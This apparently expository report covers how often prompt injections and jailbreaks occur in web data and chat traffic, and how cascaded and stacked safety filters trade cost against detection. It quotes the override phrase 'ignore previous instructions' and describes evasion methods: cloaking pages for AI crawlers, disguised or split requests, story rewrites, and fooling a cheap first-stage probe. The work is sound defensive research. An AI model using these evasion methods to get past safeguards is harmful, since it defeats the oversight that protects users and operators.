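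Injections seem about as rare in llms.txt files, which some sites publish to guide AI systems around their pages. Signals Corps found two among the files of 113,457 sites, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 64 per million. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 files, mostly from a random sample of hosts, and reports only "a few" injections.

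### Why keyword searches miss skilled attackers

All the large scans start from phrases or names already associated with AI or with attacks. An attacker who knows this can avoid the phrases. For example, a search for "ignore previous instructions" would miss the "pre-authorized" clause that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested in emails. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they could also have missed disguised text, other languages and instructions inside images, and they present their counts as a lower bound.

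The choice of search keywords affects which kinds of attacks a study finds, as well as how many. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of injections were instructions to the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were variations on that command, so the result partly reflects the search. The same applies to Google's finding that most attacks were unsophisticated, because a search for well-known phrases would mostly find crude attacks even if skilled ones were common.

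A capable attacker can also hide from the crawler. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media. A server can also recognize an AI agent and send it a different page from the one other visitors get. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. These sites already separate AI bots from other visitors, which such an attack requires, though they weren't necessarily hiding anything.

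In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more elaborate real-world attack, a scam advertisement with a hidden prompt meant to get it past an AI system that reviews ads. The attacker combined several injection methods and had an obvious way to profit. The case shows that some attackers have moved beyond pranks, but one case can't establish how often such attacks occur.

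The scans are still useful evidence about crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract data, on 10 hosts. If thousands of sites had been using familiar phrases to steal secrets, their scan would probably have found many more. The scan doesn't support the same conclusion about attackers who write their own text.

Finding those attackers requires a sample that doesn't depend on keywords. At 8 injections per million pages, a researcher would need to examine about 375,000 random pages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling more heavily from pages with hidden text would help, since 87% of the known injections were invisible to human visitors, but it would miss attackers who use visible text.

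### Jailbreak attempts in chat traffic

Published rates of jailbreak attempts in ordinary chat traffic appear to be scarce. Model providers have the most relevant data, but their conversations are private. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) wanted to test a detector on real provider traffic but concluded that privacy restrictions made this infeasible. They instead assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from separate public sources. Jailbreaks make up 17% of that collection, but this figure reflects how the researchers built it and doesn't measure how often people attempt jailbreaks.

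In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined 2.2 million public conversations and labeled about 5% of them as jailbreaks. They labeled a conversation a jailbreak whenever an automatic scorer rated the user's messages as toxic, and a successful one if the model's replies were toxic too. This method can count someone who swears at a chatbot as an attacker and may miss someone who politely asks for a nerve agent recipe. The 5% therefore measures toxic language, and the sample is unusual because it includes conversations from two hacking events and from a site where people shared their strangest chats.

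In a month-long trial, Anthropic's weapons filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges, which gives a rough upper limit on how common one kind of jailbreak attempt is. Every attempt the filter caught is among those flags, so the attack rate can't exceed the flagged share divided by the detection rate. That limit is 0.1% of exchanges if the filter caught half of the attempts, and 0.5% if it caught a tenth. The real rate could be far lower, since some of the flags were presumably false. The limit covers only requests about weapons, and other kinds of jailbreak may be much more common.

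Providers could improve on this by publishing the results of a random audit, including the unit they counted, their definition of a jailbreak and the number of items they reviewed in each score band. They would not need to release any conversations.

### Sorting attempts by template and novelty

The mix of skill levels among attackers is harder to estimate than the attack rate, because nobody can observe skill directly. A practical start is to separate people who copy attacks from people who write new ones.

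To group injections by wording, Khodayari and colleagues converted the text to lower case, removed punctuation and replaced details such as numbers with placeholders. They then put injections that shared most of their remaining words into the same template. Across all their sources, the 15,387 injections fell into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. Another 144 templates appeared only once.

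An operator could group jailbreak attempts in the same way and compare each group with public collections. A match suggests copying. A group that appears in the operator's own traffic before it appears on a forum suggests that its first user is more capable. What people do after a block can also indicate their skill. Some give up or resend the same text, others change the wording, and a few switch to a different technique that shows they have worked out what the filter looks for.

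Groups of attacks with shared text show reuse but not who is behind it. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint took templates shared across several domains as a sign of organized tooling. They may be right, but attackers with no connection to each other can also copy the same text from a blog post. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data and were careful not to infer coordination from it.

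The number of templates seen only once can help estimate how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for this: the chance that the next item belongs to a new type is roughly the number of types seen once divided by the number of items. For the web data this is 144 / 15,387, or 0.9%. But the rule assumes that each item is a separate random draw, and many of these injections are copies of one text across a single site, so the chance that the next *site* uses a new template is probably much higher. The rule also can't account for templates that the keywords could never match.

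Caught attacks make attackers look less skilled than they are, because skilled attackers get caught less often. An operator can partly correct for this by dividing the number of caught attacks of each type by the filter's detection rate for that type. For example, if a filter catches known techniques about ten times as often as new ones, and new techniques make up 1% of caught attempts, then they make up about 9% of all attempts.

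| | Caught | Detection rate | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published templates | 990 | 95% | 1,042 |
| New techniques | 10 | 10% | 100 |

The 10% catch rate for new techniques is hard to estimate. If the filter catches only 2% of them, there were about 500 attempts and their share is 32%. One way to estimate the rate is to train a copy of the filter with one family of attacks left out, test it on that family, which is new to it, and repeat for the others. The estimate will still be too high if real attackers design their techniques to get around the filter, since nobody designed the omitted families to do that.

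### Contests, bounties and duplicated finds

Operators often learn about skilled attacks from red-team contests, in which people try to break a system with its owner's permission, and from bounties, which pay for working attacks. Operators can't estimate an attack rate from either, because nearly everyone involved is attacking. Both also distort the mix of attacks, because contestants choose techniques that suit the rules and prizes and have no reason to fear a ban. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of the attacking dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario. That figure may reflect what contestants think to try as much as what real attackers do.

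Contests are better for comparing techniques. In the same challenge, success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for a family of techniques the researchers call data poisoning. An operator could use such differences to decide what to test, then weight the results by the mix of techniques in its own traffic. Bounty reports are less useful for this because they usually leave out failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate. Contests and bounties may also miss the best attackers, who can earn more by keeping a working method secret.

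Automated red-teaming produces far more attacks, but many of them may be duplicates. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen.

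The larger collection, PISmith's, produced the weaker defense. Under the most successful of the three attacks, the model trained on it followed injections in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other model. Chance could explain a gap that small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four setups. Their plausible explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it tends to repeat that trick with new wording. The tools' own checks for variety also measured wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

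The same problem affects estimates of skill and detection. If a filter stops all of 7,000 attacks, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.04%. But if those attacks are rewordings of 20 techniques, there are only 20 independent cases, and the filter might still fail on up to about 15% of similar techniques. Grouping attacks by wording, as Khodayari and colleagues did, would not fully solve this, because two very different texts can use the same trick. The researchers Zorz describes instead sorted attacks by technique and rewarded their attack tool for finding new ones.

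### The public email challenge

Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes Fiu, the email assistant that withstood more than 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. Fiu had only a few lines of instructions about injections. More than 2,000 people emailed it. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and compliance audits, and wrote in several languages.

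The earlier limit of 0.05% per attempt assumes that the emails were independent, but one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which are hardly 20 independent tests. Applying the rule of three to people instead gives a limit of 0.15% per person. The contest gives no limit for other assistants, since it tested one model with one set of instructions.

Several features of the contest probably made Fiu harder to beat than an ordinary assistant. Its instructions named the file attackers wanted. To save money, Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to emails, so attackers got almost no feedback and also had to persuade it to answer. He thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 single attempts. After about 500 emails, Fiu also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity."

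Fiu initially read the emails in batches, and an obvious attack at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval later changed the setup so that Fiu read each email separately. An attack that arrives among ordinary mail would not have this disadvantage.

Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, though he still wouldn't give an agent unlimited permissions. That seems fair, since the result is good evidence that this model resists single emails from a large crowd of mostly casual attackers.

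### Tracking change

Estimates go out of date as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues collected data from February to December 2023, trained a detector on jailbreaks from the first month, and tested it on later months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

A change like this barely affects the alarm count. The detection rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, so an operator who kept using the old figure would underestimate the attack rate by only about 5%, even though about 27 times as many attacks would have got through.

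Attacks can change in this way without becoming more sophisticated. Creo and colleagues found that toxic conversations were about as complex as ordinary ones on nearly every measure they tried, and that the complexity of users' messages stayed fairly stable over time. They took this as a sign that there is a limit to how sophisticated a jailbreak ordinary people can write. Measures such as vocabulary and readability are a weak test of this because a short, plain sentence can be a clever attack. Even if the limit exists, people can find new attacks within it that a detector misses.

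Piet and colleagues reduced the decline by retraining their detector every week on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% without new human labels. It worked because new jailbreaks tended to resemble recent ones. The method fails on a completely new kind of attack, which the detector will label harmless and then learn to ignore. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

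To find new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it caught some computer-generated attacks that were not in the detector's training data. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for analysts. It would also help estimate attack rates, because it gives a second count of attacks based on different evidence.

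An operator can track changes in its traffic by keeping one old version of the filter running without letting it block anything. If that version starts flagging a larger share of traffic, the traffic must have changed, because the filter hasn't. Sending a fixed set of known attacks through the live filter each week reveals changes in the filter. Neither check would detect a new technique, so the operator also needs regular random audits.

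Attack counts from small audits vary a lot by chance. If a weekly audit finds 10 attacks on average, the count will fall between 4 and 17 in about 97% of weeks, even if the attack rate stays the same. If the attack rate doubled, the count would exceed 17 in only about 70% of weeks, so confirming the increase may take two or three weeks. Combining several weeks of counts gives a steadier estimate but delays the warning.

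### Deciding with an uncertain estimate

An operator should report the whole range of plausible attack rates, because a single figure of 0.077% is misleadingly precise when a plausible error in the false positive rate could reduce it to 0.015%. The report should also state the unit, the dates and the definition of an attack. It should warn separately about attacks that neither the filter nor the reviewers can recognize, because the operator cannot estimate their number from the caught attacks.

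The estimated range of attack rates may be narrow enough to choose a threshold. PromptShield's looser threshold is better than its strict one whenever the likelihood-ratio cut-off is below about 33. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is 0.13 at the higher attack rate and 0.65 at the lower one, so the looser threshold is better either way and the operator needn't spend more on measurement. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the cut-offs are 13 and 65, and the better threshold depends on which attack rate is right. It would then be worth labeling several hundred thousand more harmless items to find out.

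## Cheap filters first, costly filters second

Every score takes computing power. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of its weapons filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. When attacks are rare, nearly all of that extra compute is spent checking harmless messages. A cascade reduces it by running a low-compute filter on everything and a high-compute one only on the items the first filter flags as suspicious.

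### What a cascade costs and what it catches

In the simplest cascade, the system blocks an item only if both filters flag it. The two filters' rates therefore multiply:

final detection rate = cheap filter's detection rate × costly filter's detection rate

final false positive rate = cheap filter's false positive rate × costly filter's false positive rate

The costly filter's rates here are its rates on the items that reach it. The compute cost depends on how many items the cheap filter escalates, or passes on:

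cost per item = cost of cheap filter + share escalated × cost of costly filter

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost this way in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They count only harmless traffic because they assume attacks are a negligible share of all traffic. The share escalated is then the cheap filter's false positive rate.

The table shows a hypothetical cascade of two filters at four thresholds for the first filter. The first filter, a probe, adds 0.1% to the model's compute. The second, a guard model, would add 25% if it ran on every item, and it flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless items it checks. The probe's scores follow bell curves, with attacks averaging three standard deviations above harmless items. In the last column, attackers have learned to lower their probe scores by two standard deviations, but the guard model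 is as accurate as before.

| Harmless items escalated | Added compute | Final false positive rate | Final detection | Final detection, adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 89% | 51% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.05% | 82% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.01% | 67% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.001% | 42% | 2% |
| Guard model reads everything | 25% | 1% | 90% | 90% |

An attack that the probe misses never reaches the guard model. At the 1% setting the probe catches 75% of ordinary attacks, so even a perfect guard model couldn't raise the final detection rate above 75%. The guard model can, however, clear the probe's false alarms. The probe's threshold therefore has to be loose.

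A loose threshold matters even more against skilled attackers. Lowering the escalation rate from 5% to 1% reduces detection of ordinary attackers by 15 percentage points, but it cuts detection of adaptive attackers by about two thirds. These adaptive attackers only had to learn to fool the cheaper filter.

The products in the table are a simplification. The guard model will probably flag a larger share of the harmless items that reach it than it would of ordinary traffic, because those items look suspicious. The next section discusses how often two filters make the same mistakes.

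### How loose is loose enough?

The cost rule for thresholds can be adapted to escalation. Let p be the probability that an item is an attack, given its score from the cheap filter. Sending it to the costly filter is worthwhile when

p × costly filter's detection rate × cost of a miss > cost of the second check + (1 − p) × costly filter's false positive rate × cost of a false positive

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a false positive, 10,000 to a miss and 0.001 to a second check. With the guard model from the table, escalating reduces expected loss whenever p is above about 1.2 in a million. Blocking on the probe's score alone reduces it only when p is above 1 in 10,000. The threshold for escalating should therefore be about 80 times lower than the threshold for blocking on the probe's score alone.

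If 1 item in 100,000 is an attack, the cheap filter has to escalate anything with a likelihood ratio above about 0.12, including many items that look more like harmless traffic than like attacks. An operator who sets this filter's threshold as if no other filter followed will set it far too high.

Attack surges affect running costs as well as error rates. At the 5% setting, the invented cascade escalates 5% of traffic when attacks are rare but about 14% when 1 item in 10 is an attack. An operator needs spare guard-model capacity for surges, or must decide in advance whether unchecked items go through. Otherwise an attacker could flood the guard model with obvious attacks and slip a better one past while it is overloaded.

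Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested real cascades on prompts about biological weapons. Using a probe or a single retrained layer of the guarded model as the first filter cut compute to less than a tenth without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first filter removed more of that classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They warn that these results may not hold against people who attack the first filter directly, which they did not test.

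They also suggested two improvements. One was to factor the first filter's score into the final decision, which Anthropic's next system did. The other was to have the first filter sort items into harmless, harmful and unsure, and escalate only the unsure ones, as Google's system did.

### From separate filters to whole exchanges

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making banned chemicals. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

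In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replaced that version's separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single classifier that reads both together. It scores the prompt, then continues scoring after each batch of tokens in the answer. This helps against harmful questions split into pieces across a computer program, because the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

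Disguises of this kind also give the attacker less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond normally, but 32% when answering through one such attack and 49% through another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to process every answer. The researchers then put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it. They set the smaller classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier tests, which escalated about 10% of traffic. This change, newer models and other engineering improvements together cut compute by a factor of 5.4.

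Most of that saving came from the newer large classifier, which by itself cost a third as much to run. Everything else, including the cascade, contributed a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier still read everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, and halving the share of traffic escalated would have saved only about 12%. To save much more, the researchers needed a far cheaper first check.

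### How the probe works

The probe multiplies the guarded model's activations at every layer by learned weights and adds the products to get a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

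The probe is harder to train than to run because its training labels apply only to whole exchanges, but it has to classify an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose two exchanges open with the same innocent question about fermentation, and in one of them the user goes on to ask about growing a pathogen. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of being harmful.

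The researchers made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger the probe. They also weighted each position in the training loss by how harmful it looked to the probe:

weight at position t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

Here z_t is the averaged logit at position t. A position with a logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The innocent opening therefore has almost no influence on training, and the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, any high-scoring stretch gets a large weight and a large penalty. This weighting suits live use, where one high score is enough to interrupt an answer.

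On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe performed worse without the averaging or the weighting, or with fewer layers. But the attacks were recorded against other defenses, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a serious fault in a filter that blocks requests but matters much less in one that escalates them.

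The final system pairs the probe with the Haiku classifier and gives their logits nearly equal weight when it judges an escalated exchange:

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

If the probe's logit is 2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier's is −3 (5%), the final score is −0.25, slightly below even odds of harm. The exact weights probably matter little, since equal weights performed close to the best in the researchers' tests of a similar pair.

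From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it scored live traffic alongside the existing safeguards. It escalated 5.5% of traffic and flagged 0.05%, so about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries. Some of the flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate should be somewhat lower than 0.05%.

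### Four systems and 21 serious findings

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each of their four systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards.

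The table's last column gives 95% intervals, calculated assuming the findings follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

| System | Relative compute | Live traffic refused | Findings | Attack queries | Findings per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) |
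| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The final system needs about an eighth as much compute as the previous cascade and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. Nearly all of that added cost comes from the Haiku classifier, so halving the share of traffic escalated to it would cut the added cost almost in half.

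The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first looks. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% with its original system to 0.05%. But the version of the original design in the table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused more traffic than either of the two systems before it. Small differences may mean little, since the figures come from different periods and partly from different models.

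The ranking by robustness is the weakest result, because all four intervals overlap. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, it would still have had about a 15% chance of producing one finding or none. Together, the three newer systems had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judging whole exchanges helped, but almost no evidence about which of the three newer systems is best. Distinguishing a rate of 5 findings per million queries from a rate of 9 would take roughly 8 million queries per system, about 40 times as many as the final system received.

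Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one persistent attacker can send thousands of related queries. For the two cascades, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, let attackers see sample questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for attacks that worked on everything. Those changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the cascades may be better than their counts suggest. The guarded models differed too.

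The paper also reports that in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Participants in the bounty program hadn't found one for the previous cascade either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure to find one in the same kind of program is therefore weak evidence that the final system would withstand such experts.

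Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded through bugs in the surrounding infrastructure rather than classifier errors, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. A cascade has more connections where bugs can occur than a single filter does, and an exchange that a bug keeps from the guard model gets through just as easily as one the probe misses.

### Google's two thresholds

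*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe reads only the prompt and has two thresholds. The cascade lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and immediately flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to spot cyberattacks, decides the cases in between.

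A simple probe that averages over every token missed 99% of attacks buried in long computer code, because a few harmful lines barely change the average of several hundred thousand tokens. Training on long prompts helped but cost 22 times as much. The researchers then had the probe average over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest result, so that harmless text elsewhere couldn't dilute the attack. This version missed 3%, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

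They set thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. For one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks, these weights amount to a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 10. That would be right if, for example, 1 prompt in 10,000 was an attack and a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Because false alarms on security questions have a low weight, the filter is most likely to mistakenly flag security professionals, whose complaints about Anthropic's filters came up earlier.

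The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Flash, each working alone.

| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26% | 14% |
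| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42% | 21% |

Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies that about 2% of prompts go to Flash. The setting with the lowest error sends more, but the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

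The last row of the table shows the weakness against adaptive attacks. To make these attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each request inside a story, and the researchers checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers. This is a fairly mild test, because the attacker wrote each story without revising it. The researchers also tried an attacker that revised its prompt over ten rounds of feedback, but it did worse than ten fresh attempts. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

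Attackers' ability to retry is also a reason to keep routing deterministic. In theory, an operator can meet an exact compute budget by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, but an attacker could then resend the same prompt until the more lenient pair was applied.

### Which routing rule suits which traffic

Anthropic's and Google's accuracy figures aren't comparable because the systems detect different things in different models, but their routing rules can be compared. Both let through anything that gets a low enough probe score, so neither has an advantage against an attacker who can fool the probe completely. They differ in how they handle high scores.

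Blocking high-scoring items immediately saves money only if there are many of them. Suppose that 0.1% of harmless items and 46% of attacks score above the upper threshold in the invented cascade from the start of this section. The table shows what happens above that threshold in a million items.

| Attack rate | Attacks above the upper threshold | Harmless items above it | Share of guard-model calls saved |
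|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 46,000 | 900 | 35% |

At the lower attack rate, blocking immediately would refuse 1,000 harmless requests to stop 5 attacks, and would save almost nothing. The guard model should check those items first, as in Anthropic's design. At the higher rate, 98% of the items above the upper threshold are attacks, and blocking them immediately leaves the guard model free for harder cases. Google's rule suits situations with many crude attacks, such as a public demo or a day when a jailbreak template is circulating. An operator with changing traffic could set the upper threshold too high for any item to reach on ordinary days and lower it during a surge.

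Skilled attackers' prompts will rarely score above the upper threshold, so the important choice against them is how to decide the uncertain cases. Under Google's rule, an attacker who reaches the middle band needs to fool only the language model. Under Anthropic's, the probe's logit still has a 55% weight in the final score, so a prompt that fools the classifier can still be blocked. But averaging can also help the attacker. If an attack barely gets escalated, with a probe logit of −2, and the classifier gives it a logit of 2 (an 88% chance of harm), the final score is −0.2, which might not be high enough to block an attack that the classifier alone would have caught.

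For rare, skilled attacks with severe consequences, an operator might therefore combine the filters' scores but also let the second filter block a request on its own when it is confident enough. This would add some false alarms, but only among the few percent of traffic that gets escalated.

### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's first filter has a simpler task than its second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threat types and blocks answers that fall into a high-risk category. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers a public model of the same kind, explains that this reasoning takes a lot of time and compute, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose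 which content the reasoning model checks.

A topic filter is harder to evade with a cover story than a filter that looks for harm. Someone who claims to be a vaccine researcher may sound harmless, but the request is still about biology, so it gets escalated. Codes and substitute words can still get past a topic filter, because a recipe written in terms of "food flavorings" may not look like chemistry. OpenAI partly addresses this by using several topic classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, and escalating if any of them flags the request.

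The drawback is that the filter also sends every harmless conversation on the topic to the reasoning model. This is manageable in a general chatbot where few people discuss virology. In a coding product, where much ordinary work touches on security, the filter might escalate so many conversations that it saves very little computation.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes. A false alarm at this stage makes the user wait briefly, which is much less disruptive than a refusal, so these classifiers can also use a loose threshold.

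The system card includes results from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, which tested the model and its safeguards together. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. Detection therefore rose by 16.7 percentage points and false positives by 3.7. By the likelihood-ratio rule, the change is worthwhile if the cut-off is below the ratio of these increases, about 4.5. A cut-off that low is plausible for biology traffic when a miss could be catastrophic.

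OpenAI also had four private companies try to jailbreak the system, and told them which stage had blocked each attempt. This is a sensible way to test a cascade, because an attacker who knows the first filter let something through can concentrate on the second. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has put mitigations in place.

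In November, a newer model turned out to depend on the classifiers to block requests about evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the system-level biology classifiers switched off rarely refused these requests in a test, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request on that test even without the classifiers.

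## When a second filter misses the same attacks

Unlike a cascade, a stack lets any single filter block an item, so an attack succeeds only if every filter misses it. Operators build stacks hoping that each filter will catch what the others miss.

### The argument for stacking

The usual argument for stacking filters depends on their misses being independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If so, the miss rates multiply. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%.

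Stacking filters relies on their mistakes being independent, which people often assume without measuring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of defense. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends stacking defenses on the grounds that different ones probably make uncorrelated mistakes. For AI agents, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists whether defenses fail independently as a key unanswered question.

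For two filters that check the same items, the exact formula is:

share of attacks that get past both = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

p1 and p2 are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same attacks. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

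| Correlation | Attacks that get past both | Second filter's miss rate on attacks the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two filters' misses nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through both, compared with independent misses. At 0.6, the second filter still stops about a third of the attacks the first one missed, so it helps, but much less than it would if the misses were independent.

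Two filters can have correlated misses even if their designs share nothing. Suppose 94% of attacks are easy and each filter misses 5% of those, while 6% are hard and each filter misses 90% of those. Each filter then misses about 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 5% of attacks get past both, because most of the hard ones do. The correlation between their misses is about 0.45, and it comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard attacks.

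### Two judges and a rulebook

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the correlation between misses for filters that check an agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands, before they run. The test set included 560 actions that a filter should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

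Pairing one judge with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and the judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Getting the second judge from another company barely helped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared models' answers to exam questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Exam questions are only indirect evidence about filters, but these results give no reason to expect a second vendor's guard model to fail independently.

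But the rulebook missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and similar infrastructure, which its rules didn't cover. Even if its misses are independent of the other filter's, a filter with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other one misses. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the filters, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that none of them matches.

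### Seven safeguards under attack

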